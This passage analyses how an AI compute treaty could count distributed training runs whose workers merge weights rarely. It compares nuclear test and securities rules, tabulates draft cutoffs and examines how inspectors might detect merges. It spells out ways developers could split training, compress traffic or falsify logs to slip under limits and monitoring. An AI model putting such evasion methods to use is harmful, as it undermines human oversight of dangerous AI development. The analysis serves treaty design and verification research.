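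The treaty allowed a group of explosions to have a total yield of up to 1,500 kilotons if each explosion stayed within 150 kilotons and the other side could identify each one and determine its yield separately. If the other side couldn't do this, the whole group was limited to 150 kilotons.

The governments did not define a weapon test in this way until 1990, when they signed a new protocol to the 1974 treaty. Under the protocol, several explosions are one test if they all occur within 0.1 seconds and within a circle two kilometres in diameter, and the yield of the test is the sum of their yields. Explosions cannot be chained together into a longer test, because the protocol limits the total duration and area rather than the gaps between explosions. The limit on weapon tests had existed for sixteen years before the governments agreed on what counted as one test, and both treaties entered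 into force in December 1990.

### Why seconds worked for explosions

A time interval suited explosions partly because each side estimated the other's yields largely from seismic waves, the vibrations that travel through the ground. If two explosions happen close together in time and space, their waves overlap, and a distant observer may be unable to tell how large each one was. The rule on group explosions therefore permits a larger total only if observers can measure each explosion separately.

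Training has no equivalent to overlapping waves. If inspectors can measure the compute of four workers, they can measure it and add it up equally well whether the workers merge every hour or every month. Rare merges may, however, make it harder to discover that the workers are connected.

The other reason is that a government that spaced out its explosions to satisfy the rule lost most of the benefit the rule was meant to deny it. An underground explosion releases its energy in about a millionth of a second, and the energy then disperses, so two 100-kiloton explosions an hour apart do not produce the effect of one 200-kiloton explosion. They also do not show whether a 200-kiloton warhead would work, and Scher and colleagues describe the purpose of the 1974 limit as hindering the development of larger warheads.

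A worker's weights can sit on a disk for a year and still contain everything the worker has learned. Delaying synchronization reduces model quality only if the workers keep training separately in the meantime, and over the intervals tested with DiLoCo, that loss grows gradually. A developer that lengthened its interval to just beyond a legal cutoff in that range would lose only a little quality and gain the right to count each worker separately.

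The justification for a time interval therefore applies to distributed training only if negotiators can set the cutoff at the point where separate training ruins the merged model. The experiments have not established such a point.

The kind of interval also differs, because the nuclear treaties measure the time between one explosion and the next, while a frequency cutoff would measure the time between exchanges as all the workers continue to train. If negotiators copied the nuclear definition literally, they would look at when the workers trained. In Schedule C all four train simultaneously, so the time between them is zero. If their sites were close enough together, the copied definition would therefore count them as one run, even though they do not synchronize for 90 days.

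The actual numbers would be useless for training. In the standing example, a single optimizer step takes 8.3 seconds, so even workers that synchronized at every step would exceed the five-second limit for group explosions. The method of choosing the number matters more. The nuclear negotiators could start from what seismographs could distinguish and how much a delay would hinder the party that carried out the explosions. For training, the equivalent would be to start from how e changes with the interval, which is mostly unknown at the intervals where a developer would have most to gain.

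### When several securities offerings are one

American securities law has a closer equivalent to compute structuring. A company that sells shares or other securities normally has to register the offering with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and publish detailed information. Some offerings are exempt, such as small ones or sales to experienced investors. A company could try to avoid registration by splitting a large offering into smaller ones that each qualify for an exemption. Lawyers call the decision to treat several offerings as one "integration".

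For decades, the SEC used five factors to decide whether to integrate offerings: whether they were part of a single financing plan, involved the same class of security, took place at about the same time, brought in the same type of payment and served the same general purpose. No single factor was decisive. Similar questions would help with the four workers, which share a plan, starting weights and a purpose. But companies found the test's results hard to predict, and a developer about to spend tens of millions of dollars on a training run would have the same problem.

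Rule 152, which the SEC rewrote in 2020, relies more on time. It includes safe harbours, which are sets of facts that protect a company without further argument. Under the main one, the SEC will not integrate two offerings if more than 30 days pass between the end of one and the start of the other, subject to some conditions on advertising to the public. An earlier safe harbour for private offerings required six months. The SEC could shorten the period so much because it was balancing convenience against the risk of abuse, and no natural boundary set either figure.

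Under Rule 152, offerings less than 30 days apart can still count as separate if the company shows from the circumstances that each one meets the registration requirements or qualifies for its own exemption. A longer gap is not always enough, because the rule does not protect transactions that comply technically but are part of a plan or scheme to evade registration.

For training, this combination would be harder to evade than a frequency cutoff alone. A developer whose workers went without synchronizing for longer than the safe-harbour period could normally count their training as separate runs, unless it had divided the training to avoid the limit. Regulators would then need to examine motive in fewer cases than under a rule based entirely on it. Motive would still be difficult to prove in a dispute between governments, since neither could expect the other to hand over a company's internal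 planning documents.

The 30 days in Rule 152 are also a pause between completed offerings. In Schedule B, the workers keep training during the 30 days between merges, so the safe harbour would not apply if negotiators copied it exactly. It would not apply to Schedule C either, because the four workers train side by side. A developer could qualify only by training the copies one after another, with more than 30 days between them. That would make the project much slower but would not necessarily make the merged model worse.

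More basically, the two rules are meant to prevent different things. Registration protects investors by giving them information. If each of three offerings is properly exempt, the investors in each have whatever protection the law considers sufficient, and it doesn't matter that the company ends up with three times as much money. A compute limit exists because the danger comes from the total amount of compute accumulated.

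American law uses a different method to limit a total. Regulation Crowdfunding lets small companies raise money from the public online, but limits each company to $5 million in any 12-month period. A company can divide this amount into as many offerings as it likes, because the limit applies to their sum.

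## Possible frequency cutoffs and what each leaves uncounted

The limit on crowdfunding works because a company's total carries over from one offering to the next. A frequency cutoff for training needs a similar rule, because if a worker's total reset to zero at every merge, the choice of cutoff would hardly matter.

### What a merge does to the count

Suppose each merge ends one run and starts another. The four workers in Schedule A merge 1,875 times, so their training breaks into 7,500 pieces of about 4.8e20 FLOP, each about 20 times smaller than even the MIRI draft's reporting threshold of 1e22. Counting the four workers together between merges raises each piece to only 1.9e21 FLOP. Under this rule, less training would count toward the treaty's thresholds as workers merged more often. In ordinary data-parallel training, where workers merge at every step, each run would be a single step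 of 3.8e18 FLOP.

A frequency rule therefore needs a clause that adds up compute across merges, and that clause has to treat frequent and rare merges differently. If it assigned the merged model all the compute its workers had used, even Schedule C's single merge would produce a total of 3.6e24 FLOP, and the cutoff would have no effect. The clause could instead read: "A worker's total continues through every merge. It includes the other workers' compute for any period in which they merge at least as often as the cutoff requires."

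If Schedule A meets the cutoff, each worker's total is 3.6e24 FLOP and the training is over the limit. If Schedule B does not meet it, each worker ends with a total of 0.9e24 FLOP, even though from day 30 it trains weights that all four workers produced. That total omits the other 2.7e24 FLOP, three-quarters of the compute behind the final model. The negotiators would also have to prevent a developer from retiring its workers after a merge and starting new ones from the merged weights with totals of zero. They could do this by adding the sentence "A worker that starts from existing weights inherits the largest total of any worker that produced them."

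This wording still allows some frequent merging. If the four workers synchronize at every step for a fraction x of the run and train separately for the rest, each worker's total is (0.9 + 2.7x) × 1e24 FLOP. That total stays within the limit if x is at most 3.7%, or about 3.3 days out of 90. In that time the workers take nearly 35,000 steps, more than the 24,000 steps of ordinary training that preceded the main DiLoCo test by Douillard and colleagues. Rare merging probably depends most on shared training at the start, which the developer could do without breaking the rule.

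### Six draft rules

The table applies six possible cutoffs to the three schedules. Each row completes the sentence "Workers belong to one run if they ...", and the clause on carrying totals forward applies in every row. "One run" means a total of 3.6e24 FLOP, which the treaty would ban, while "four runs" means four totals of 0.9e24 FLOP, each of which it would permit.

| Draft rule | Schedule A | Schedule B | Schedule C |
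|---|---|---|---|
| merge at least once every 10,400 local steps | One run | Four runs | Four runs |
| merge at least once every 24 hours | One run | Four runs | Four runs |
| merge before any of them has used more than 1e22 FLOP since the last merge | One run | Four runs | Four runs |
| merge more than ten times in total | One run | Four runs | Four runs |
| each send more than one terabyte of weights or updates per day | One run | Four runs | Four runs |
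| merge at all | One run | One run | One run |

The numbers are illustrative. The first three cutoffs set the same interval in the running example, where each worker takes about 10,400 steps and uses 1e22 FLOP in 24 hours. They would set different intervals if the developer changed the batch size or the chips.

### Steps and hours

A limit in local steps would be easy to compare with the research, because most papers report H in steps. But the developer can change the count by changing the batch size. In the standing example, workers that merge every 13 hours take about 5,600 steps between merges and count as one run. If the developer halves the batch to 8 million tokens, the same workers take about 11,300 steps in 13 hours and count as four runs.

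Halving the batch would probably reduce quality only slightly. Charles and colleagues found that the best batch size grows with the number of workers, so a batch that is too small could do some harm. The main drawback is likely to be slower training, because the steps have to run one after another and chips often process small batches less efficiently.

A limit in hours avoids this problem but depends on the speed of the hardware. In a simulation of network needs, Charles and colleagues estimated that a step takes 0.8 seconds for a model with 10 billion parameters and 26 seconds for one with 405 billion. A day is therefore 108,000 steps for the first model but only about 3,300 for the second. The longest interval in the DiLoCo experiments was 2,000 steps, so the developer of the larger model could exceed a 24-hour limit without going far beyond what researchers have tested.

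Faster chips make the same limit stricter. If the workers in the standing example had chips twice as fast, they would take 20,800 steps in 24 hours, and their copies would drift further apart before they could merge and still count as separate runs. A treaty meant to last for decades would therefore have to revise the limit as hardware improved.

The developer could also pause between merges. Suppose the workers train for 2,000 steps, which takes 4.6 hours, then wait to merge until just over 24 hours after the previous merge. They count as four runs, but the model is as good as if they had merged every 2,000 steps without pausing. Training takes about 470 days instead of 90, and the chips are free for other permitted work during the pauses. Counting only hours of active training would remove this option, although chip speed would still affect the result.

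Both limits also cover some work that the negotiators probably don't want to restrict. Kryś and colleagues describe how decentralised training could let people build a shared model from conversations, car telemetry or CCTV recordings without handing the data to a central company. Participants may merge every few minutes or every night. They would count as one run even if they belonged to different organisations in different countries, and one participant's compute could push the whole group over a threshold.

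### Compute between merges

A limit on the FLOP each worker uses between merges is harder to manipulate. The table shows how long a day's worth of training in the standing example would take under different conditions.

| Change to the standing example | Steps | Hours | FLOP per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,400 | 24 | 1e22 |
| Batches half as large | 20,800 | 24 | 1e22 |
| Chips twice as fast | 10,400 | 12 | 1e22 |
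| Workers idle half the time | 10,400 | 48 | 1e22 |

Tokens work almost as well as FLOP. In the standing example, 1e22 FLOP is about 42 billion tokens per worker. But a 10-billion-parameter model uses only a quarter as much compute on 42 billion tokens, so a limit in tokens would treat large and small models differently. A treaty that already counts FLOP for its main limit might as well use FLOP here too.

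A FLOP cutoff also covers training split among very small workers. Suppose a thousand workers use 0.9e22 FLOP each over 90 days and merge once at the end. Under a cutoff in steps or hours, they would be a thousand separate runs, each below the MIRI draft's reporting threshold, although together they used 9e24 FLOP. Under the FLOP cutoff, they are one run because none of them used more than 1e22 FLOP before the merge. This works only if the cutoff is at least as high as the reporting threshold.

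Counting training as one run if participants merge even once would also cover more projects that are harmless. If 200 hospitals each used 1e20 FLOP to train a shared medical model and merged once, their total would be 2e22 FLOP and they would need the inspectors' approval, though none would need it alone. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let its technical body exempt medical technology and other activities it considers safe.

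However, equal amounts of compute do not always cause equal drift. The learning rate usually falls during training, so later steps move the weights less. Later training tolerates longer intervals, according to He and colleagues, who cite an older rule that makes the interval inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. Charles and colleagues lowered the learning rate to 5% of its peak by the end of training. Under the older rule, their last intervals would be 400 times as long as those at the peak. A fixed cutoff would then restrict a developer much more at the start of a run than at the end.

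Acker and colleagues recommend a different pattern, with shorter intervals towards the end of pre-training and in later stages, and longer ones in the stable middle period. Neither team tried intervals close to 10,400 steps, so it is unclear when a developer could exceed the cutoff with the least harm to training.

The simplest adjustment is to merge just after each worker has used 1e22 FLOP. The developer would then merge 89 times in 90 days, at intervals about five times as long as the longest Douillard and colleagues tested. If the negotiators instead set the cutoff at 4.8e20 FLOP (the interval in Schedule A), a developer could exceed it by merging every 501 steps, and the loss in quality would be too small to measure.

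### The number of merges

A limit on the number of merges would be the easiest cutoff to write down. With a limit of ten, Schedule A is one run and Schedule B is four. Lowering the limit to two would make Schedule B one run as well, because it has three merges. Schedule C would remain four runs unless the limit were zero.

Under the limit of ten, the developer would do best to use all ten merges. Spread evenly, they would be nine days, or about 94,000 steps, apart. If language models behaved like the model trained on hospital records, which gained most from its first five to ten merges, the developer would lose very little under this limit. The developer could also do several merges close together early on, when the copies may be most likely to settle into different solutions, and let the workers train separately for most of the remaining time.

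How often workers can merge under a ten-merge limit also depends on the length of the run. In a ten-day run they could merge every day and still count as separate, but in a three-year run they could merge only about once every 110 days. Two runs with the same interval could therefore fall on opposite sides of the limit because one was longer.

For some methods, the number of merges is unclear. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues let eight workers mix their weights in pairs, so each round involves four exchanges but no merge of the whole group. If an exchange fails, the round continues with weaker mixing. Negotiators would have to decide whether a round counts as four merges, one or none. The simplest rule would be to let each worker take in other workers' weights at most ten times.

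### Data exchanged and the bandwidth test

The weights of a 40-billion-parameter model in a 16-bit format take up 80 gigabytes. A worker that sends all of them at each merge sends 833 terabytes a day in data-parallel training and 1.7 terabytes a day in Schedule A. It averages 2.7 gigabytes a day in Schedule B and 0.9 gigabytes in Schedule C. A limit of one terabyte a day therefore separates Schedule A from Schedules B and C, but only if the developer does not compress the data.

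Streaming DiLoCo sent four bits per number with no loss in quality. Doing the same in Schedule A would reduce its traffic to about 0.4 terabytes a day, and its workers would then count as four runs, although they merged as often as before. Using Covenant-72B's more than 146-fold compression instead would reduce the traffic to about 11 gigabytes a day. To count Schedule A as one run even then, the negotiators would need a limit of about 10 gigabytes a day. If such a low limit covered every transfer of weights, it would also apply to unrelated projects whose sites kept daily backups of each other's models.

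The MIRI draft has no limit on data, only the bandwidth test of 25 gigabits per second in its cluster definition. A simplified calculation shows why this test cannot detect periodic averaging on its own. The 80 gigabytes of weights are 640 gigabits, and a step takes 8.3 seconds, so a worker that spreads each exchange over the whole interval needs

640 / (8.3 × H) gigabits per second.

| H | Bandwidth needed (gigabits per second) |
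|---|---|
| 1 | 77 |
| 2 | 39 |
| 3 | 26 |
| 4 | 19 |
| 500 | 0.15 |

At H = 4 or higher, the workers could use connections too slow to meet the test. The calculation assumes that one uncompressed copy of the weights is sent in one direction. It also assumes that workers keep training during an exchange, as they do in Streaming DiLoCo but not in basic DiLoCo.

The simulation by Charles and colleagues gives higher but comparable values of H. Keeping the chips busy 95% of the time while training a 405-billion-parameter model required 324 gigabits per second with data-parallel training, 34 at H = 100 and 13 at H = 300. If the developer let the chips sit idle half the time, 19 gigabits per second was enough at H = 10. Researchers have measured the loss in quality at intervals this short, and it is small.

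*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips to make large-scale training impractically slow. Under the limits it considers, communication would take more than 99% of training time. Any method that cuts communication would therefore speed up training almost in proportion, and a developer can combine several such methods. A limit strict enough for data-parallel training could be far too loose for DiLoCo with compression.

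MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that the cluster definition left distributed training feasible, even though the wording of the shared-workload test already covered it. The amended definition also includes groups of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount on 16 H100s. This extends monitoring to more groups of chips but doesn't affect the four workers, which are already covered clusters.

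### Any merge at all

In the table, only the "any merge at all" cutoff covers Schedule C. It is barely a frequency rule, since one merge has the same effect as a thousand. It resembles the European approach of adding up the compute behind a model.

A developer could comply by never averaging the four models. It could instead run all four and combine their predictions, as Margaret Li and colleagues did with their experts. This would not necessarily reduce quality, but each answer would take four times as much compute. The developer could also train a new model on the four models' outputs, which the treaty would have to regulate separately.

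The rule would affect much ordinary work. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* describes averaging checkpoints from a single run to improve a model and to predict how it will perform after the learning rate has fallen. The rule must therefore count shared training only once. If it added the totals of six such checkpoints, a run of 0.5e24 FLOP would appear as almost 3e24.

Developers also merge models to save money. In *Improving Training Efficiency and Reducing Maintenance Costs via Language Specific Model Merging* (2026), researchers trained a separate adapter, a small set of additional weights, for each language and then merged them. This took 2.2 hours instead of 3.4 because the adapters could train in parallel. When the researchers later added English examples, they retrained only the English adapter, which cost about $32 instead of $120. The merged model performed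 about as well as one trained on all the languages together.

Such projects use very little compute of their own, but training the model they start from may have used a lot. Many open models from before the treaty took more than 1e24 FLOP to train. If the rule counted that earlier compute, anyone who averaged two lightly modified versions of such a model would exceed the limit with a calculation that takes seconds. The rule would have to exclude compute from before the treaty, or count only the training done after the two versions separated.

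The case is harder when the person who merges the models did not train them. Suppose two companies start from the same small public model, train their own versions with 0.9e24 FLOP each and publish the weights. A student then averages them. The training behind the merged model totals 1.8e24 FLOP, but neither company planned this and the student used almost no compute. Cutoffs based on steps, hours or FLOP would not count the merge because it happened only once. A cutoff of "any merge at all" would count it, and the negotiators would have to decide who had broken the treaty.

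### When splitting pays

For every cutoff except the last, the developer's cheapest response is to merge slightly less often than the rule requires. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many sub-runs there are, how large they are and how much compute the merge wastes. Let K be the number of sub-runs, f the size of each as a fraction of the limit, and e the efficiency factor. The merged model is then worth K × f × e times the limit. A developer with one undivided run can reach the limit exactly, so splitting produces a better model whenever

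K × f × e > 1.

With four workers at 90% of the limit, the break-even value of e is 1 / (4 × 0.9) = 0.28. With eight it is 0.14, so a cutoff deters the developer only if merging just beyond it wastes more than 86% of the compute. In general, splitting benefits the developer when K × e > 1/f. At f = 0.9, this means the merged model must be worth more than 1.11 times the compute of a single worker. A cutoff would therefore deter every developer only if merging just beyond it added almost nothing.

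In a test that closely matches this situation, Douillard and colleagues gave every worker the same number of steps and varied the number of workers, so total compute grew with each worker added. The table uses their results for randomly divided data and converts perplexity into compute by interpolating between single-worker results, as before.

| Workers | Perplexity | Measured e | Break-even e | Value of merged model relative to the limit |
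|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.23 | 0.97 | 0.28 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 15.08 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 4.3 |
| 16 | 15.02 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 4.7 |
| 64 | 14.95 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 5.2 |

Splitting helps in every row, even with 64 workers that waste 91% of their compute. But the benefit levels off at about five times the limit, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's naive extrapolation that 10,000 workers would put the merged model at 1,500 times the limit. The results come from one small model, though, and its workers had already shared 24,000 steps of training.

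*The Closing Window* (2026) states that training thresholds are effective only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters and models trained below the threshold are not dangerous. Splitting undermines the second condition if four permitted runs can produce a model equivalent to one trained at 3.5 times the limit. The paper concludes that a treaty would need additional monitoring or restrictions if developers could train catastrophically dangerous models across individually permitted clusters.

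The results in the table are all for workers that merged every 500 steps. Nobody has measured e for a language model whose workers merge every 10,400 steps, and rough extrapolation does not settle whether that cutoff would deter anyone. Increasing the interval from 50 to 1,000 steps cancelled out the gain from about 1.8 times as much compute. If each doubling of the interval contributed equally to that loss, eight workers at 10,400 steps would have an e of about 0.33, and splitting would still be worthwhile. But Douillard and colleagues saw little change below 500 steps. If the whole loss came from the last doubling, and every further doubling caused the same loss again, e would be about 0.05 and splitting would be pointless. The break-even value of 0.14 lies between these two guesses.

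Estimates based on loss may also overstate how well splitting works. If rare merges regularly weakened models in later training as much as they did in the experiment by Acker and colleagues, a merged model could be worth much less than its loss suggests, and a shorter interval might be enough for a cutoff.

The break-even condition also leaves out money. At an e of 0.15, a developer with eight workers would pay for 7.2 times the permitted compute to get a model equivalent to one trained with 1.08 times the permitted compute. Few companies would do that. A government that believed its security depended on a better model might, but it would probably want a gain larger than 8%. So a cutoff could start to deter developers while e was still well above the break-even value.

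### The argument from continuity

Some might reject all these cutoffs on the grounds that the schedules form a continuous range. The argument runs as follows:

1. As the interval between merges grows, the merged model gets worse gradually, and at no point does one run become several.
2. Any cutoff therefore separates two schedules that differ by a single step and produce practically the same model.
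3. A rule that bans one of these schedules and permits the other draws an arbitrary line.
4. A limit with an arbitrary line does not work.
5. No frequency cutoff works.

The evidence supports the first premise for intervals of up to about 2,000 steps. Nobody knows whether it holds for longer intervals, and if averaging suddenly fails at one of them, the negotiators could set the cutoff there. If the first premise is true, the second and third follow easily, at least if "arbitrary" means that a slightly different number would have worked just as well.

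The fourth premise is false, because the law often draws arbitrary lines on continuous scales. A speed limit of 50 kilometres per hour works even though driving at 51 is hardly more dangerous. Scher and colleagues note that treaties often use numerical caps because they prevent disputes over vaguer wording. They cite the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships. They also admit that there is no clear line between AI chips and other chips, so their draft relies on a cluster's computing capacity instead. Their limit of 1e24 FLOP is just as arbitrary, so the argument from continuity, if sound, would rule out compute limits altogether.

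An arbitrary line fails when a small change is enough to cross it and brings a large gain. A frequency cutoff has this problem, unlike the limits in the examples above. Driving at 49 instead of 51 achieves nearly everything the law was meant to. A developer who stops training at 0.99e24 FLOP has a model close to the largest the treaty allows. But when four workers lengthen their synchronization interval from 10,400 steps to 10,401, the total compute they may use rises from 1e24 FLOP to 4e24, and the longer interval barely changes the merged model.

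Lawmakers accept some cutoffs of this kind. If a law imposes duties on firms with 50 employees, some firms will stop hiring at 49, but this does limited harm because the law still covers most of the workforce. Scher and colleagues, however, compare the creation of a single superintelligence to a mass thermonuclear exchange. An agreement based on that view must not let even a few developers quadruple their compute.

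The negotiators could reduce the jump with a sliding scale. The treaty could multiply the total compute by an agreed value of e for each interval, instead of counting the other workers' compute fully or not at all. Adding one step to the interval would then change the count only slightly. At an e of 0.65, the four workers' 3.6e24 FLOP would count as 2.3e24 and exceed the limit. They would be within the limit only if e fell below 0.28, the point at which splitting no longer gives an advantage.

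A sliding scale would need an agreed value of e for every combination of interval, number of workers and model size, including long intervals that no one has measured. Better merging methods would raise those values, and the treaty would undercount until the parties updated them. A developer that found such a method would have a strong incentive to keep it secret.

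## What inspectors would need to see

Regulators can apply a sliding scale or a fixed cutoff only if they know how often the workers merged their weights. An inspector would have to establish whether two sites trained copies of the same model and how often weights passed between them. A developer who wants its workers counted separately will report few merges or none, so the inspector's main job is to rule out unreported merges.

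An inspector's chances of success depend heavily on whether the developer declared the training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) likewise separates checking that declarations of AI chip use are accurate and that the declared uses follow the rules from looking for undeclared uses, both at known data centres and at unreported ones.

### Records of declared training

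In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that developers keep a transcript of every training run, containing the settings, the training data in the order it was used, and checkpoints saved along the way. The chips' built-in software would also save the weights in their memory at random moments and record a hash of them, a short code that changes if the weights change. Inspectors could later pick a chip, read its hashes and ask the developer for the transcript of the run that produced those weights. To protect trade secrets, the checks would run on an isolated group of chips that both sides trust.

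Shavit designed this scheme to check the size and content of a run, but inspectors could use the same records to look for merges. They would begin with the training code, which the draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* requires developers to submit in advance for runs of this size. For Schedule A, the code would contain an instruction to average the weights every 500 steps. For Schedule C, it might contain no merging step, because a separate program can average the finished models. The code is evidence of what the developer planned, so inspectors would still have to find out what the workers did.

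The starting weights are also informative. Shavit would require every run to start from random weights produced by a known generator and a short number called a seed. This is meant to stop a developer from reporting one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last one ended. Under Schedule B, the developer could not declare a new run on day 30, because the workers continue from averaged weights. The rule would not affect Schedule C, in which every worker starts from random weights and trains to the end. But if the developer declares the same seed and model design for all four workers, inspectors know before training begins that they are copies of one model. That alone doesn't prove the developer will merge them, since researchers also reuse a seed to compare different settings.

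Logs and checkpoints can help date the merges. In basic DiLoCo, all workers hold identical weights just after a merge, so checkpoints saved at that moment have the same hash. Inspectors could confirm the merge by comparing hashes, without seeing the weights. This method doesn't work for gossip methods or Streaming DiLoCo, where the workers' complete weights may never be identical.

### Re-running parts of the training

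A log can be false, so inspectors also need to test it. Shavit builds on a 2021 method called proof of learning. Inspectors choose two successive checkpoints, start from the earlier one, and train on the recorded data. They then check that the result is close enough to the later checkpoint:

distance between the recorded and re-run weights < ε,

where ε is a small allowance for differences between chips.

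If a worker trained alone between the two checkpoints, inspectors can reproduce the second by re-running the training from that worker's records alone. If it merged in other workers' weights, the re-run should not reproduce the second checkpoint unless inspectors add those weights at the right step. A successful re-run from those records alone is therefore evidence that no merge took place between the checkpoints. Inspectors need records from all the workers involved to verify a declared merge, and verifying it also establishes that the workers are connected.

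Inspectors cannot repeat the whole training, so they have to take samples. Suppose they divide one worker's 937,500 steps into N stretches of 500 and re-run s of them at random. If k stretches contain an unreported merge, the chance of hitting at least one is roughly

1 − (1 − s/N)^k.

The table gives the share of one worker's training that inspectors must re-run to have a 90% chance of finding a merge. It excludes any merge at the very end, because that merge comes after the worker's own training.

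| Actual schedule | Merges before the end | Share to re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Every 500 steps (Schedule A) | 1,874 | About 0.05% (one stretch) |
| Every 10,400 steps | 90 | 2.5% |
| Ten merges, evenly spaced | 9 | 23% |
| Every 30 days (Schedule B) | 2 | 68% |
| Once, after training (Schedule C) | 0 | No amount is enough |

At 10,400 steps, the merge interval set by the one-day cutoff, the re-runs would take a little over two days on chips as fast as the worker's own, compared with about two months for Schedule B. A cutoff that restricts only frequent merging therefore takes fairly little computing to check, because it permits the infrequent merges that inspectors would struggle to find. A rule against all merging would require inspectors to find even merges as infrequent as those in the bottom row of the table.

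A checkpoint has to include the optimizer's running estimates as well as the weights, so one checkpoint of a 40-billion-parameter model trained with Adam takes up about 400 gigabytes. If all four workers saved one every 500 steps, the developer would have to store about 3,000 terabytes. Inspectors could accept fewer checkpoints, but each re-run would then have to cover more training steps.

### How much of this works

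Researchers have tested re-running on a small scale. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) built a system that lets a customer check the work of a company it pays to fine-tune a model. The company seals its records before it learns which steps the auditor will re-run. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the auditor caught skipped updates and false reports of the loss and of how far the weights had moved. In separate tests on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, the researchers re-ran 2,100 steps and reproduced them bit for bit.

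This is encouraging, but the company trained only a small adapter, with no other workers. Pre-training a 40-billion-parameter model involves far more chips, and Shavit expects small hardware differences to make exact repetition impossible. Inspectors would then have to set ε high enough to allow for this noise but low enough to detect a merge. Workers that have drifted apart for thousands of steps should be easy to distinguish from noise, although someone would need to test this.

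Xia and colleagues also used the company's reports of loss and weight changes to choose which steps to check. Compared with purely random checks, this cut the auditor's time by 49% and 67% in tests with wrong learning rates, but raised it by 38% when the company had skipped updates. A merge changes all the weights at once, so it would probably stand out in an honest log. Their seal prevents the company from altering a record later, but it does not prove that the record was true or that the training before a checkpoint happened as claimed.

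Shavit notes that researchers had already found ways to fool the original proof-of-learning method with false transcripts, and that a government might spend more on a false transcript than the training itself cost. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed further checks that caught all the attacks published up to then. One has the developer commit to a random seed in advance. Another lets inspectors test whether a particular text was in the recent training data, because a model temporarily fits that data too closely.

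The second check might also help detect merges. If one worker's checkpoint fits text that only another worker had recently trained on, weights have probably passed between them. But averaging four copies might make this trace too weak to find, and Choi and colleagues designed the check for ordinary training data rather than for merges.

### Six layers of verification

Inspectors can use more than the developer's records. Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence, or "layers", each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own. The middle column of the table applies them to merges.

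| Layer | Possible evidence of merges | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of the code, data and weights a chip used | Some features exist, but researchers have repeatedly broken similar ones |
| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between groups of chips | Proposed; the analysis is unsolved |
| Sensors for power use and similar signals | Little direct evidence, but they could reveal undeclared work | Proposed; several technical problems remain |
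| Whistleblower programmes | Staff reports of planned or past merges | Used in other fields; effectiveness here is unclear |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistent accounts of how the sites worked together | Used in other fields; effectiveness here is unclear |
| National intelligence | Communications between the sites or their staff | In use, but hard for other countries to check |

Network taps come closest to observing a merge directly, but rare merges leave less evidence for them to record. If inspectors recorded all traffic between the sites during a randomly chosen 1% of the 90 days, about 22 hours, they would expect to record about 19 of Schedule A's merges but would have roughly a 3% chance of recording any of Schedule B's three.

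Baker and colleagues expect the technical layers to remain open to circumvention until substantial further research is done. They also limit their study to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. At 40% of peak speed, each worker in the running example needs only about 290 H100s, and all four together need about 1,200. A treaty with a limit of 1e24 FLOP would therefore require more precise verification than Baker and colleagues set out to provide.

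### A merge after training

Under Schedule C, the workers exchange no data with each other, so a network tap would have no exchange to record. After the four workers finish, somebody averages their four 80-gigabyte files. An ordinary computer can do this, so monitoring AI chips would not reveal it. The person who does the averaging need not have trained anything and could do it years later.

Inspectors may still be able to detect the merge afterwards. If a model is a weighted average of the four workers' final weights, then every one of its weights satisfies

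m = a1 × w1 + a2 × w2 + a3 × w3 + a4 × w4,

with the same four numbers a1 to a4 throughout. In a plain average each of them is 0.25. There are 40 billion such equations and only four unknowns, so a sample of a few thousand weights would be enough to expose a plain merge. An unrelated model would not fit. If the developer trained the merged model further, the fit would be looser, and inspectors would need to know how much later training the test can tolerate.

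The test requires the workers' actual weights, because it can't be calculated from hashes. The draft treaty lets inspectors request checkpoints, including the final model, from every run between 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP. That covers each of the four workers, but would not cover a worker that used less than 1e22 FLOP. The final weights of all four total only 320 gigabytes, so a treaty could reasonably require inspectors or developers to keep them permanently, even if they deleted the other checkpoints.

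Inspectors also need the merged model. If the developer publishes it or runs it on monitored chips, inspectors can compare it with the stored weights. Without the stored weights, they would learn much less from the merged model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a cryptographic method that lets a developer prove how well a model performs on an auditor's test without revealing its weights. The proof took 131 seconds to produce for a model with 13 billion parameters. The method deliberately leaves out the training history, so it could show that a model is better than one worker's compute would normally allow, but not how it became that good.

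### Undeclared training

How often a site's chips synchronize makes little difference if inspectors do not know that the site exists. Under the draft treaty, using 0.9e24 FLOP on one worker without reporting it is a violation even if that worker never exchanges any weights. Inspectors would need to know the synchronization interval only to decide whether the developer had also carried out a banned run of 3.6e24 FLOP.

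Article VII gives inspectors continuous access to chips at known sites so they can check what the chips are doing. Inspectors may use cameras, measure power and network activity, and re-run declared work at their own facility. If these methods cannot provide enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off, even if inspectors have not proved that prohibited training took place. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need physical access until engineers develop chips that can reliably report their own use.

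Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would have to examine to find large-scale training. Suppose there are 100,000 H100s, each saving a snapshot of its weights every ten days on average. By his formula, inspectors would need to examine about 2,100 chips a year for a 90% chance of finding one that had worked on the 3.6e24 FLOP in the example. To find a chip from one particular worker, they would need to examine about 8,500. The formula does not depend on the interval between merges. Once inspectors find a chip, they can demand the matching transcript, and a developer that cannot supply one is already under suspicion.

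For undeclared sites, inspectors would depend on records of who bought and received AI chips, and on people who know about the training. Developers could also rent chips, and Kryś and colleagues point out that a run split among several cloud companies will be hard to detect unless the companies share information. They describe work on such detection as preliminary.

Article X protects whistleblowers from retaliation and obliges governments to offer them and their families asylum or similar protection. Staff are especially valuable sources on one-time merges because they can report the plan beforehand. Baker and colleagues caution that how well whistleblower programmes work depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are, and a single merge requires very few people.

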